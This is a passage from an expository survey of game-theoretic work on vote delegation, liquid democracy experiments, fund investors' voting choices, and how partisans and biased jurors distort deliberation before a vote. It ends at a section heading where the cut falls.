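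A perfectly informed expert is a strong requirement, and Dhillon and colleagues show that the argument can do without one. It is enough that one truth-seeker's optimal weight exceeds the sum of the other truth-seekers' weights. With precisions qₑ for the expert and qᵢ for the others, this means that

log(qₑ/(1−qₑ)) > Σ log(qᵢ/(1−qᵢ)).

If the expert's weight exceeds the others' combined weight, no combination of the others' signals can outweigh the expert's. The expert then has no reason to vote against their own signal, and delegators have no reason to regret following it. The committee of three satisfies this condition because the expert's weight is 1.39 and the other two members' weights total 0.81.

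But the condition quickly becomes demanding as the group grows. If the other truth-seekers all have a precision of 0.6, the expert's precision must exceed

- 69.2% with two others,
- 83.5% with four,
- 96.2% with eight, and
- 99.97% with twenty.

Delegating to the strongest member isn't always the best choice in the earlier committee of four either, because the efficient rule overrules that member if the other three all disagree.

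### Why direct voting is not dominance solvable

By Proposition 6, the game with the same kind of electorate but no delegation isn't dominance solvable. It has several efficient equilibria in which equally informed voters play different roles, and also equilibria in which the same alternative wins in both states.

The proof generalizes the table for nine voters. Suppose A has the larger partisan camp. If E + L of the other ordinary voters always vote B and the rest abstain, then without our voter the vote is tied in state a and B wins in state b, so always voting A is our voter's only best reply. Under a different combination of the others' strategies, the tie occurs in state b, and always voting B is the only best reply. Abstaining isn't weakly dominated either. None of these three strategies is ever eliminated, so the voter can't choose among them without predicting what the others will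 do.

The proposition needs to include the condition that U be at least E + L + 1, which its proof relies on but its statement omits. The condition matters because with one perfect expert, one ordinary voter and no partisans, the ordinary voter should always abstain, and the game is dominance solvable without delegation.

The proposition also states that if L is greater than E, there is an inefficient equilibrium in which all the ordinary voters abstain. This is true if L exceeds E by at least two. In the nine-voter example L exceeds E by only one, so if everyone else abstains, a single ordinary voter can create a tie in state b by always voting B, which raises the group's accuracy from 50% to 75%. There is still a different bad equilibrium, in which all four ordinary voters always vote A.

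Voters sometimes have a simple way to coordinate without delegation. If E is greater than L, as in the committee of three with a perfect expert, the ordinary voters can all abstain and leave the decision to the experts. This equilibrium is efficient, but elimination doesn't lead voters to it.

### What delegation takes for granted

Delegation frees voters from predicting each other's behavior, but they still need to know a good deal about the expert. The two-round argument makes these assumptions:

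- Voters know who the expert is and that the expert wants the correct outcome.
- They know that the expert's evidence outweighs everyone else's combined. Unless the expert is perfectly informed, the expert has to know this too, or sincere voting might not look like the best choice.
- They expect the expert not to use a weakly dominated strategy.

The third assumption doesn't have to hold with certainty. If voter 2 thinks the expert will vote against their own signal with probability e, perhaps by marking the wrong box, then voter 2 expects the expert's ballot to be right with probability 0.8 − 0.6e. Voter 2's and voter 3's signals together can shift the odds by at most a factor of 2.25, so delegation remains voter 2's best choice, whatever voter 3 does, as long as the expert's ballot is right at least 69.2% of the time. This holds for e up to about 18%.

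Börgers and Li (2018), in *Strategically Simple Mechanisms*, generally describe situations that require this little reasoning. They call a mechanism strategically simple if people can choose well using only their beliefs about what the others want and the certainty that the others avoid weakly dominated strategies. Nobody has to consider what the others believe about anyone else.

In one example, a seller names a price, up to some cap, and a single buyer accepts or refuses. The buyer should accept whenever the item is worth more than the price, so the seller only needs a belief about how much the buyer values the item. If both name a price at the same time, the seller has to predict the buyer's offer, which depends on what the buyer thinks the seller will ask, which depends on what the seller thinks the buyer will offer, and so on.

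Their formal definition covers people who are uncertain about each other's preferences, so it doesn't apply directly to voters with common values, but the contrast is still useful here. Delegating to a strong expert resembles the sale at a named price, because voter 2 only has to predict what a rational expert will do. Talk in a code that nobody has agreed on resembles the sale with simultaneous offers, because each person has to reason about the other's beliefs, the other's beliefs about theirs, and so on without end. The next table compares the assumptions behind the efficient outcome in the committee of three.

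| | Delegation | Talk without a shared language | Talk with a shared language |
|---|---|---|---|
| The expert's goal | Known | Known | Known |
| The expert's precision | Known | Known | Known, or stated in the report |
| What the expert must believe | The others' combined evidence is weaker | The others will read the message as intended | Nobody reads messages backward, and somebody may be listening |
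| What the others must believe | The expert won't use a weakly dominated strategy | The expert is honest, which depends on what the expert expects of them, and so on | The expert is rational and knows that they share a language |
| Rounds of elimination needed | Two | No number is enough | Two |

Delegation has a clear advantage over the case in the middle column. Its advantage over talk in a shared language is smaller, because both take two rounds and both need an expert whose evidence outweighs the others'. But a voter can look up the effect of a delegated ballot in the voting rules, while a report depends on a convention that each member must trust the others to share.

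Talk does better in the row on precision because a speaker can say how precise their information is, while a voter who delegates has to judge the delegate's precision beforehand.

### A single adviser

The same contrast appears when one person takes advice from another without a vote. In *Optimally Biased Expertise*, Ilinov, Matveenko and colleagues (2022) study a principal who needs to choose the action that matches an unknown state, and an agent who can investigate the state at a personal cost. Both want the right action, though they may start with different opinions about which state is likely. The principal can let the agent decide, or ask for a recommendation and then decide.

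In their simplest example, the right action is worth 1 to both the principal and the agent, and the agent can learn the state for certain at a cost. Suppose the cost is 0.2 and both think the two states are equally likely. An agent with the power to decide will investigate, because being right for certain is worth 0.8 after the cost and guessing is worth only 0.5. The principal then gets 1. The agent faces an ordinary decision problem and doesn't have to predict how anyone will respond.

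If the agent can only recommend an action, the same result is possible when the agent investigates and reports honestly and the principal follows the advice. But if the principal ignores recommendations, the agent has no reason to investigate. The recommendation is then a guess, so the principal is right to ignore it, and both get 0.5. Nobody gathers evidence in this babbling equilibrium, whereas members of the committee of three still have their signals when they babble and can use them when they vote.

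Ilinov and colleagues find the same pattern in their full model, where the agent can choose how thoroughly to investigate each possibility. The equilibrium under delegation is unique, while communication has an equilibrium that reproduces the delegation outcome and also a babbling equilibrium. They expect others in between, such as ones in which the agent only ever recommends some of the possible actions. They leave open whether communication has equilibria that the principal would prefer to delegation.

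The equivalence between communication and delegation depends on every action being either right or wrong. If the principal instead had to choose a number as close as possible to the true one, any difference of opinion would tempt the principal to adjust the agent's recommendation, and communication would no longer directly reproduce the delegation outcome.

Delegation gives a unique equilibrium in this model because only one person has a decision to make after the principal chooses the agent. A committee that delegates still has several voters, who could all delegate their votes to the wrong person. This is why Dhillon and colleagues have to remove weakly dominated strategies, while Ilinov and colleagues don't.

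The comparison also changes if the person taking advice has evidence of their own. In *Accept or Reject?*, Garfagnini, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2014) consider a principal who must accept or reject a project of uncertain quality, with advice from an informed but biased agent. Cheap talk and delegation give the same result if the principal has no private information and the bias is small. Cheap talk is better if the principal has private information, because the principal can combine that information with the advice. Voters who delegate cannot do this. In the committee of three this makes no difference, since the signals of voters 2 and 3 could never change the efficient decision, but with a weaker expert they could.

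## What delegation loses when the expert is not good enough or not known

Delegating a vote gives the expert more weight but removes the delegator's own signal. In the committee of three this does no harm, because the other two signals should never overrule the expert. Dhillon and colleagues also consider a committee of nine, in which the expert has precision 0.7 and the eight ordinary members have precision 0.6. The expert's signal is worth log(0.7/0.3) ÷ log(0.6/0.4), or about 2.1, ordinary signals, so the expert should have more influence than any other member but shouldn't decide alone.

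### Nine members

The committee's chance of being right depends on how its members use their signals and ballots:

| What the members do | Chance of being right |
|---|---|
| Report truthfully, then vote for the likelier alternative | 76.0% |
| One ordinary member delegates to the expert, the rest vote sincerely | 75.9% |
| All vote sincerely | 75.7% |
| The expert decides alone | 70.0% |

Truthful talk and sincere voting lead to different decisions only when three ordinary members agree with the expert and five disagree. Under sincere voting, the five win by one vote. Members who have heard all the reports side with the expert instead, because the expert's signal is worth slightly more than two ordinary signals, and the five outnumber the three by only two. This split occurs 17% of the time, and the expert's side is then right 50.9% of the time, so talk raises the chance of a correct decision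 by only 0.3 percentage points.

If one ordinary member delegates, the expert casts two ballots and seven others cast one each. Two is close enough to 2.1 that the committee makes the best possible use of those eight signals, but it ignores the delegator's. This changes the decision when the delegator and two other members agree with the expert and the remaining five disagree. Members who had talked would side with the expert, but the ballots go five to four the other way because nobody learns that the delegator agreed. Losing that signal leaves the committee 0.1 points worse off.

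These gaps are small because the expert's signal is barely worth two ordinary ones. If the expert's precision were 0.8, the signal would be worth 3.4 ordinary ones. The group would then be right 82.3% of the time with truthful talk, 81.4% under the best plan with two delegators, 80% if the expert decided alone, and 78.0% with sincere voting.

Talk can use every signal because members can report their signals and still vote. Delegation does as well as talk when the delegators have no information to report. In the earlier committee of four, with precisions of 0.8, 0.7, 0.65 and 0.6, voting alone could be right at most 80.7% of the time. If a fifth member whose signal is pure noise joins and delegates to the strongest member, the committee is right 82.1% of the time. The strongest member then casts two ballots and loses only if the other three all disagree, which is the efficient rule. Dhillon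 and colleagues call for three such newcomers, but one is enough. They prove that, with an even prior, a committee with enough completely uninformed voters can always reach the efficient outcome by delegating.

### How many should delegate

In Proposition 3, Dhillon and colleagues work out the best number of delegators for a committee with one expert and an odd number of members, N. They consider only neutral strategies, in which a voter votes sincerely, always abstains, or delegates to the same person whatever the signal. Let w be the number of ordinary signals that the expert's signal is worth.

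- If w is below 2, everyone should vote sincerely.
- If w is at least 2, the number of delegators should be w rounded down, minus one, up to a maximum of (N − 1)/2. The rest should vote sincerely.

Suppose k members have already delegated and voter 2 is considering it. Voter 2's choice matters only if voter 2's signal contradicts the expert's and the other ballots are tied. The expert casts k + 1 of those ballots, so a tie requires k + 1 more ordinary members to vote against the expert than with them. Adding voter 2's own signal gives a net k + 2 ordinary signals against the expert's one. Voter 2 should delegate only if w is at least k + 2.

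In the committee of nine, the expert is right 50.9% of the time when the first member's delegation changes the outcome. If a second member also delegated, the expert would be right in only 40.9% of the cases where that second delegation changed the outcome.

| Members who delegate to the expert | Chance of being right |
|---|---|
| 0 | 75.7% |
| 1 | 75.9% |
| 2 | 74.1% |
| 3 | 71.6% |
| 4 or more | 70.0% |

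The best number of ballots to delegate to the expert doesn't grow with the size of the committee. An expert worth 2.1 ordinary signals should receive one extra ballot whether the committee has 9 members or 901.

Delegation beats voting without it only if w is above 2 and no more than (N + 1)/2. Below that range nobody should delegate, and above it the expert should decide alone, which the others can also arrange by abstaining. With three members, no value of w falls in the range, so delegation in the committee of three reached the same 80% as abstention and only made that result easier to find.

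Non-neutral strategies sometimes do better. A voter might delegate after signal a and vote B after signal b, so that the delegation carries some information. Dhillon and colleagues give an example in which all the best equilibria work this way, but they think such strategies require too much coordination to be a useful benchmark.

### Coordinating on the right delegators

Exactly one of the eight ordinary members should delegate, but they are identical, so the game gives no way to choose which one. If each delegates with probability 1/8, so that one does on average, the committee is right 75.1% of the time, which is worse than if no one could delegate. If all eight use the same probability, the best is about 1.4%, which improves on sincere voting by only 0.01 percentage points.

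The members could also settle into an equilibrium with far too much delegation. In Dhillon and colleagues' example, two ordinary members delegate to the expert, and three others each delegate to a different ordinary member. The expert then casts three ballots and three ordinary members cast two each, so the expert loses only if all three vote the other way. The committee is right 72.0% of the time.

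No member can improve on this alone. Suppose one of the expert's two delegators takes the ballot back. This changes the result only if the delegator and two of the three ordinary ballot-holders disagree with the expert while the third agrees. That is a net two ordinary signals against the expert's signal, which is worth 2.1, so the delegator does better by leaving the ballot with the expert. The four people who cast ballots have the right weights relative to each other, but the committee doesn't use the other five members' signals.

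All the other members could delegate to one ordinary member, who is right 60% of the time. This is an equilibrium because nobody could change the result by taking back their own ballot. It exists in a committee of three and also in a committee of 1,001, where a sincere majority would almost certainly be right.

In the committee of three, ruling out weakly dominated strategies excluded this outcome, but that argument fails here because the expert's precision is only 0.7. Dhillon and colleagues note that in typical committees such bad equilibria survive the removal of weakly dominated strategies. They also mention the German Pirate Party, whose members delegated large numbers of votes to a few celebrities.

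### When precision is private

So far we have assumed that everyone knows everyone's precision. Campbell, Casella and colleagues (2022), in *Liquid Democracy. Two Experiments on Delegation in Voting*, study committees in which voters know who the experts are and how good they are, but each ordinary voter's precision is known only to that voter. They look for equilibria in which all ordinary voters follow the same rule, so voters don't have to coordinate on who delegates. Each ordinary voter delegates if their precision is below a cutoff and votes sincerely otherwise.

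The simplest example has three voters. One is an expert with precision 0.7, and each of the other two has a precision drawn uniformly between 0.5 and 0.7. In equilibrium, these two delegate if their precision is below 0.572, which happens with probability 36% for each. A voter with precision 0.6 should therefore vote, despite knowing that the expert is better.

The reason is again pivotal. Voter 2's decision to delegate matters only if voter 3 votes, and both have signals that contradict the expert's. Because voter 3 chose to vote, voter 3's precision lies between 0.572 and 0.7, and averages 0.636. At the cutoff q, the chance that the expert is right and the other two are wrong must equal the chance of the reverse:

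0.7 × (1 − q) × (1 − 0.636) = 0.3 × q × 0.636

This gives q = 0.572. With this cutoff the committee is right 71.2% of the time, compared with 70% for the expert alone and 69.6% if all three always vote.

In *Liquid Democracy. Two Experiments on Delegation in Voting* (2024), a later version of the same paper, Mooers, Campbell and colleagues prove that when the prior is even and the numbers of voters and experts are both odd, some equilibrium with delegation always beats universal sincere voting. The result requires some chance that an ordinary voter knows almost nothing. If every ordinary voter has a precision of at least 0.65 and a single expert has 0.75, even the weakest ordinary signal is worth more than half as much as the expert's, and universal voting is better however many voters there are.

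Delegation is less useful when voters don't know who the expert is. Dhillon and colleagues describe three voters, two with the same known precision and a third who either has that precision too or knows the state for certain. If the known precision is 0.7 and the third voter has a 50% chance of being certain, the group is right 84.7% of the time when everyone votes and 85% when the other two delegate to the third. Someone who saw all the evidence would be right 89.2% of the time.

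The three voters could reach that figure under cumulative voting, where each has one vote and may cast any fraction of it. Ordinary voters cast 0.4 of a vote, and a voter who is certain casts a whole vote, which outweighs two ordinary voters together. As in truthful talk, the person who knows how good the evidence is decides how much it should count.

### An experiment with known odds

Mooers and colleagues tested whether people delegate as sparingly as they should. In the summer of 2021 they recruited 150 people, mostly students at Columbia University and Barnard College, for ten sessions over Zoom. In each round, the participants had to choose which of two boxes held a prize. Each received a message naming one box and the probability that the message was right, which was 70% for experts and a random number between 50% and 70% for the others.

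Participants voted in groups of five with one expert or groups of fifteen with three. Experts had to vote. In some rounds, non-experts could vote or delegate to an expert, whom the computer picked at random if there were several. In the remaining rounds, they could vote or abstain. Everyone played 40 rounds, and the roles changed from round to round.

In the best equilibria of the kind described above, delegation and abstention should both have helped a little:

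| | Groups of 5 | Groups of 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Cutoff for delegating | 0.543 | 0.532 |
| Share of non-experts who should delegate | 21.5% | 16.2% |
| Chance of being right with delegation | 73.1% | 84.3% |
| Cutoff for abstaining | 0.580 | 0.580 |
| Share of non-experts who should abstain | 40% | 40% |
| Chance of being right with abstention | 72.4% | 84.9% |
| Chance of being right if all vote | 71.7% | 83.2% |

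Delegating too much can hurt a group more than delegating the right amount helps it. In groups of fifteen, the largest possible loss from a wrong cutoff is more than six times the largest possible gain. The range of cutoffs that beat universal voting is also half as wide for delegation as for abstention.

Participants delegated two to three times as often as they should have. The average cutoff was 0.604 in groups of five and 0.614 in groups of fifteen. Abstention, by contrast, came close to the predicted rate. Participants delegated less when their own messages were more reliable, so they weren't choosing at random. A voter whose colleagues delegate too much should delegate less, so they weren't adapting to each other either.

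To judge the effect on decisions, Mooers and colleagues estimated what each group would have chosen if everyone had voted. The two systems usually produced the same outcome, so the researchers also simulated the experiment 100,000 times by drawing participants at random from their data, and compared the systems in the cases where the outcomes differed. Universal voting was right more often than delegation in 85% of the simulations for groups of five and 67% for groups of fifteen. It was right more often than abstention in 48% and 26%, respectively.

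Some of the loss in the groups of five was bad luck, because the experts' messages there were right only 66.7% of the time. At the cutoffs people used, delegation should have done about as well as universal voting. Luck doesn't explain the loss in the larger groups, where messages were about as reliable as intended. The cutoffs alone would produce a loss of just under 3% relative to universal voting in those groups, and the actual loss was 2.7%.

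### An experiment with moving dots

People who read that their own information is 55% reliable and an expert's is 70% reliable might delegate simply because they have two numbers to compare. Mooers and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment without these numbers, using 550 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk. Participants saw 300 moving dots for one second. Either 5% or 3% of the dots moved together to the left or right, and the rest moved at random. Participants said which way they thought the dots were going. They then chose whether to vote or delegate in one half of the experiment, and whether to vote or abstain in the other.

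Groups had 5, 15 or 125 members. The experts were the 20% of each group who had scored best over the previous 40 tasks. Because everyone had already given an answer, the researchers knew how each group would have decided if all its members had voted.

About half of the participants chose to delegate, and between a quarter and a third chose to abstain, as Campbell and colleagues report. Groups of five were right about 65% of the time, and the groups of 125 were right 90 to 95% of the time. Universal voting did best at every size. The simulations again compared the systems in the cases where they disagreed:

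| Group size | Simulations in which universal voting beat delegation | Simulations in which universal voting beat abstention |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 87% | 58% |
| 15 | 97% | 69% |
| 125 | 95% | 48% |

Participants judged their own accuracy well but overestimated the experts' accuracy. On the easier version of the task, they thought they were right 58% of the time and were actually right 59% of the time. They thought the experts were right 71% of the time, but the true figure was 63%. On the harder version, they put the experts at 70%, but the true figure was 59%. Mooers and colleagues suggest that people overlooked regression to the mean. Some experts had qualified through a lucky run and were less accurate afterward.

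This mistake could account for a good deal of delegation. An expert who is right 63% of the time is worth about 1.6 colleagues who are right 58% of the time, so by the rule in Proposition 3 a typical member of a group of five shouldn't delegate. If the expert were right 71% of the time, they would be worth 2.8 such colleagues, and one member should delegate.

People's beliefs about the experts' precision can't explain all of the excess delegation, because delegation was also too common in the first experiment, where participants knew that precision. Even after allowing for those beliefs, delegation in the second experiment was much more common than abstention. Mooers and colleagues considered whether people are ashamed to abstain, but that would lead to too little abstention, and abstention in the first experiment was about right. Their preferred explanation is that people offered the chance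 to delegate compare themselves with the expert and forget that others may be delegating too. This fits with their finding that group size made no difference to how often people delegated.

In both experiments, participants could delegate only to people who were better informed on average, which favored delegation. The experiments were also a hard test of delegation, because no expert's signal outweighed everyone else's combined. They therefore don't cover the case in which delegating is the best choice whatever the others do.

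### Investors who can vote or leave it to the fund

Fund investors face the same choice in shareholder votes. Fund managers traditionally vote the shares they hold for investors. BlackRock began letting some investors vote for themselves in 2021, and by the third quarter of 2025 investors with over $800 billion, more than 20% of the eligible assets, had chosen to do so. The INDEX Act, a bill before the US Congress, would require passive funds to collect voting instructions from all their investors.

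*Voting Choice* (Malenko and Malenko, 2023) models a fund that owns a whole company on behalf of its investors. A proposal raises each investor's payoff by 1 in one of two equally likely states and lowers it by 1 in the other. The manager has a signal of precision p, and the investors may have signals of their own. Each investor either votes or delegates to the manager. If the investors all want the same thing and already have their information, the equilibrium amount of delegation is the best one for them as a group. Investors delegate if they know little and vote if they know more.

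Suppose instead that the investors know nothing but have different tastes. Each investor gets an extra payoff of x if the proposal passes, where x varies across investors and may be negative. An investor with a positive x who votes in favor gets x when that vote is decisive. Delegating the same vote gives (2p − 1 + x)/2, because the manager votes in favor half the time, and the proposal is then worth 2p − 1 on average, before adding x. Investors therefore delegate if x lies between −(2p − 1) and 2p − 1, and otherwise vote according to their tastes.

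Investors who keep their votes make the decision less informed for everyone, but each considers only their own payoff. Malenko and Malenko give an example with five investors and p = 0.75. When 60% of investors have mild enough tastes to delegate, letting them all choose whether to delegate gives an average payoff of 0.252, slightly more than the 0.250 they would get if the manager cast every vote. When tastes are stronger and only 30% delegate, the average payoff under free choice falls to 0.241.

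### Who bothers to find out

The number of votes a manager holds affects how much information the manager wants to buy. In another version of Malenko and Malenko's model, investors all want the same thing, but the manager and any investor who votes must pay for more precise signals. The manager receives a fraction of the investors' gains as a fee.

Two equilibria always exist. In one, everyone delegates, and the manager investigates because the manager's vote decides the outcome. In the other, nobody delegates and the manager learns nothing, so investors are right not to delegate.

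An example shows how the second equilibrium can persist. Suppose 101 investors pay the manager 1% of their gains, and the manager can raise p from 0.5 to 0.9 at a cost of 0.3. If everyone delegates, the investors gain 0.4 each, or 40.4 in total. The manager's share is 0.404, so investigating is worthwhile. Now suppose that nobody delegates and the investors, who can't afford research, vote at random. If one investor then delegated, that vote would be decisive only 8% of the time, and investigating would earn the manager about 0.03. This is less than the cost, so the manager doesn't investigate and the investors gain nothing.

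Which equilibrium is better depends on who can investigate more cheaply. If investors can, they do better by voting on their own research, because many independent signals are together more informative than one. If the manager can, investors may end up worse off for having had a choice. Breaking up a large fund's block of votes also gives a hedge fund that owns shares in the same company more reason to do its own research, because its vote is more likely to be decisive.

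Mooers and colleagues find a related problem in a committee of one expert and two others who can pay to become as well informed as the expert. The two have less reason to pay if they can delegate their votes to the expert. Whenever they would pay in a committee that allows delegation, they would also pay in one that allows only abstention, but in some cases they would pay only if they couldn't delegate.

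Malenko and Malenko also compare delegation with talk, where the manager announces the signal and investors then cast their own votes. If the investors are uninformed and the manager is unbiased, there is an equilibrium in which the manager tells the truth and the investors who follow the announcement are exactly those who would have delegated, so the votes are the same as under delegation. In practice, managers rarely announce their views before a vote, partly because regulators might treat an announcement as soliciting votes, which triggers costly disclosure rules. A biased manager might not announce the signal truthfully.

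## What partisans do to reports before a vote

Listeners have reason to doubt some speakers, such as a biased fund manager. In many groups, some members want a particular result for reasons of their own, and the others don't know who they are. These partisans matter more in the discussion than in the vote, because each has one ballot but can influence everyone who listens.

### Reports of "a" from people who always want A

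Dhillon and colleagues make the basic argument. Suppose each voter sends a message, "a" or "b", and everyone then sees how many people sent each. If more reports of "a" make listeners more confident that the state is a, a partisan of A will report "a" whatever their evidence. A report of "a" may then reflect either evidence or a preference for A, so the count is less informative.

Suppose each of three speakers has a 20% chance of being an A-partisan, who always says "a", and otherwise honestly reports a signal that is correct with probability 0.8. A speaker then says "a" with probability 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.84 in state a and 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.36 in state b, so hearing "a" multiplies the odds on state a by 2.3, instead of 4 if everyone were honest. A report of "b" keeps its full weight because there are no B-partisans and only an honest speaker would send it. Starting from even odds, two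 reports of "a" and one of "b" make state a 58% likely, compared with 80% if everyone were honest.

A truth-seeker who has no evidence, hears the count and decides alone would be right 89.6% of the time if all three speakers were honest. If some speakers may be partisans, this falls to 81.8%. Part of the loss is unavoidable because the partisans' own evidence never reaches the listener. Even a listener who could recognize partisans and disregard them would be right only 84.7% of the time. The remaining 2.9 points are lost because the listener doesn't know which reports to disregard.

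The harm comes from uncertainty about partisans, not from their presence alone. If the listener knew that exactly one of the three was an A-partisan, they could subtract one "a" from the count and treat the remaining reports as honest.

In a large group, the listener doesn't need to know which speakers are partisans. About 84% of speakers say "a" in state a and about 36% in state b, so the count reveals the state almost perfectly. *The Art of Two-Round Voting* (2025) uses this idea in a procedure with a polling round before the real vote. Partisans back their own side in both rounds. The other voters follow their signals in the first round, then vote for A in the second if the first-round tally for A was above some threshold. Any threshold between the tallies expected in the two states gives an equilibrium, and in a large electorate it leads to the decision an informed majority would make.

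The voters do have to know roughly how many partisans there are on each side. Suppose that 20% of a large electorate are partisans, all for A or all for B with equal probability, and that the truth-seekers' signals have precision 0.625. The share of people who say "a" is then:

| | Partisans favor A | Partisans favor B |
|---|---|---|
| State a | 70% | 50% |
| State b | 50% | 30% |

An even split tells the listeners nothing, however many people take part, and it happens half the time.

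The listeners discussed so far allow for partisans' bias as well as they can, but Lee and Hsiao (2025), in *When Networks Mislead*, simulated listeners who don't. They placed 1,000 voters in a network, with about a third supporting each of two candidates and a third independent. For 500 rounds, the voters told their neighbors how good they thought each candidate was. Partisans added between 1 and 10 points to their own candidate's score and took the same number off the rival's. Listeners ignored the other party's supporters but averaged in their own side's messages without correcting them.

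Under these rules exaggeration accumulates. Two partisans who each add 5 points and hear only each other would raise their estimate of their candidate by 0.45 points a round, or 227 points by the end, on a scale where true quality runs from 20 to 80. Lee and Hsiao found that such bias could overwhelm honest information when one candidate was moderately better than the other, and that placing independents in the best-connected positions limited the damage. But they assumed this behavior instead of deriving it from an equilibrium. Rational listeners would discount some of the exaggeration, since everyone in the model knows who the partisans are.

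### A juror who needs slightly less proof

Reports can become useless even when the speaker isn't a partisan. In Gerardi and Yariv's jury, a juror lied because two of the others required more proof. A smaller jury shows the harm such a lie does.

Three jurors have signals of precision 0.7 and an even prior, and they must all agree to convict. If zero, one, two or three signals indicate guilt, the probability of guilt is 7%, 30%, 70% or 93%, respectively. Juror 1 wants to convict if guilt is more than 65% likely, and jurors 2 and 3 if it is more than 75% likely. They disagree only when exactly two signals indicate guilt.

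If everyone is expected to be honest and juror 1 has an innocent signal, juror 1's report can change the verdict only when jurors 2 and 3 both have guilty signals. Guilt is then 70% likely, which is enough for juror 1 to want a conviction but not enough for the others, so juror 1 says "guilty" whatever their signal.

Jurors 2 and 3 can work this out and will ignore the report. When both have guilty signals, those signals alone make guilt 84% likely, so they convict. In 10.5% of all trials, they do so although juror 1 has seen evidence of innocence that would have led them to acquit. Juror 1 deceives nobody but still deprives them of that evidence.

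Coughlan's condition for truthful reporting, which this jury fails, assumes that the jurors know each other's thresholds.

### When jurors don't know each other's thresholds

Uncertainty about other people's preferences made the count of reports less informative. *Deliberation, Preference Uncertainty and Voting Rules* (Austen-Smith and Feddersen 2005) shows that it can also make people more honest. The paper's example has three jurors with an even prior and signals of precision q. Each juror is strict with probability s and otherwise lenient, and only the juror knows which. Strict jurors want to convict only if all three signals indicate guilt, and lenient jurors want to convict if at least one does. Everyone considers each kind of mistake equally bad.

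Suppose that two votes are enough to convict, that everyone else is honest, and that a lenient juror has an innocent signal. This juror's report changes the verdict in only two situations:

- Both of the others are strict and have guilty signals. An honest report leads to an acquittal, which the lenient juror doesn't want, and a lie leads to a conviction.
- Both of the others are lenient and have innocent signals. An honest report leads to an acquittal, which all three want, and a lie leads the other two to convict without any evidence of guilt.

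Given the juror's own innocent signal, the first situation has probability s² × q(1−q) and the second (1−s)² × [q³ + (1−q)³]. The juror should be honest if the second is at least as likely as the first. With q = 0.7 and s = 1/2, the probabilities are 5.25% and 9.25%, so honesty is better. A strict juror with a guilty signal faces the mirror image. With q = 0.7, both kinds of juror are honest if s is between about 43% and 57%. With q = 0.9, the range widens to between 26% and 74%, because a juror with a very accurate signal can expect the others' signals to match it.

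Under unanimity, the same lenient juror risks nothing by lying. If the other two turn out to have innocent signals, the juror can vote to acquit, and that one vote is enough. A lie therefore affects the verdict only when the juror, having heard the others, wants to convict, and in that case it helps.

Austen-Smith and Feddersen prove that this is a general problem with unanimity. They assume that every combination of preferences and signals is possible, that some evidence would persuade everyone to convict, and that everyone agrees on which signals point more strongly toward guilt. Under these assumptions, unanimity has an equilibrium with fully honest discussion if and only if the jurors could never disagree after sharing their evidence. Whenever honesty is possible under unanimity, it is also possible under every other threshold rule, but the example shows that the reverse is not true.

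Austen-Smith and Feddersen conclude from this result that requiring people to reveal their biases before a debate can conflict with getting them to share their evidence. In the example, if the jurors announced that two were strict and one was lenient, the lenient juror would know that the second situation was impossible, and would lie. Austen-Smith and Feddersen's model excludes partisans, though, since all the jurors in it could be persuaded either way. People who know that a speaker is a partisan can at least disregard what the speaker says.

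### Two people with private biases

People may reveal some of what they know even when full honesty is impossible. Doraszelski and colleagues studied two people who form a partnership only if both agree. Each has a signal about whether the partnership is worthwhile, and each privately knows how much they would mind a bad partnership compared with a missed opportunity. Because both must agree, the theorem on unanimity implies that they cannot share everything.

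Suppose first that only one of them can speak. Speakers who are not overly worried about either mistake report their signals honestly, while those with extreme concerns say the same thing whatever they have seen. The listener can't tell the two kinds apart, so the message is weaker evidence than a report known to be honest. If 40% of speakers are honest, the rest are split evenly between always recommending the partnership and always advising against it, and signals have precision 0.7, the message is right 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 58% of the time.

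Doraszelski and colleagues found that such a message serves as a double check. Listeners with extreme concerns ignore it. Those in the middle also ignore it if both people's signals are about equally good, because they trust their own signal more. It matters to listeners whose signal conflicts with their inclination. Suppose a cautious listener needs to be 75% sure that the partnership is worthwhile before joining, and has a favorable signal of precision 0.7. Leaving aside what can be inferred from the speaker's vote, a favorable message raises the probability from 70% to 76%, and the listener joins. An unfavorable message lowers it to 63%, and the listener refuses.

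Some speakers advise against the partnership and then vote for it. Their vote lets the listener's vote decide the outcome, and their advice makes the listener more careful. This makes sense for people who lean toward the partnership but have seen evidence against it, and for cautious people who have seen evidence in its favor.

On average, both people do better when one of them can talk than when neither can, and better still when both can, though the second speaker adds less than the first. If only one can speak, it doesn't matter which, even when one has much better evidence, because their votes still reflect whatever the message leaves out.

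### Expecting to be in the majority

In the examples so far, everyone except the partisans wanted the right decision. But people may also want opposite things from the same facts. Meirowitz (2005), in *Deliberative democracy or market democracy*, imagines neighbors choosing between their present snow-removal firm and a rival that may come more often and so cost more. Some residents want frequent visits, and others want to save money. Suppose a resident who wants to save money has heard that the rival rarely comes, and so is probably cheaper. If most people at the meeting want frequent visits, the resident could win their votes for the rival by saying it comes three times a day.

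Whether this resident should lie depends on what the others want. A false report leads them to the wrong firm if most of them also want to save money, but to the firm this resident prefers if most want frequent visits. *In Defense of Exclusionary Deliberation* (Meirowitz, 2007) proves that truthful equilibria exist if and only if people of every possible preference type are optimistic that a majority of the group shares their type.

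This can be true of both types at once if preferences are correlated. Suppose that with probability 40% all the neighbors have the same taste, and otherwise each has their own. In either case the chance of a taste for frequent visits is 60%. A resident who wants to save money then faces these odds:

| | Group of 3 | Group of 101 |
|---|---|---|
| A majority of the others agree with the resident | 50% | 41% |
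| A majority of the others disagree | 22% | 58% |

In the remaining cases the others are evenly divided, so the resident has the deciding vote and doesn't need to mislead anyone. The resident should therefore be honest in the small group and lie in the large one. Group size matters only when tastes differ, because a larger meeting makes it more certain that a minority in the population is also a minority in the meeting.

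Larger groups therefore bring more evidence but may share less of it. *In Defense of Exclusionary Deliberation* concludes that in many reasonable cases the loss from reduced sharing outweighs the gain in evidence, and that a group may do better to leave out some members chosen at random. Meirowitz's 2005 paper suggests two other remedies. If at least three people have seen every relevant fact, the others can expose a single liar. The group can also reward accurate reports, for example through a prediction market, so that people have something to lose by lying.

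Odora (2025), in *Deliberation and Voting*, reached a still more negative conclusion about large groups. In the model, one candidate is correct in some states of the world, while in others voters disagree and choose by ideology. If the electorate is large enough, truthful communication is never an equilibrium, whatever the voting rule. Odora concluded in a 2021 version of the paper that truthful talk therefore can't enable a large electorate to identify both the correct alternative, where there is one, and the alternative the majority prefers.

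### Reporting to someone outside the group

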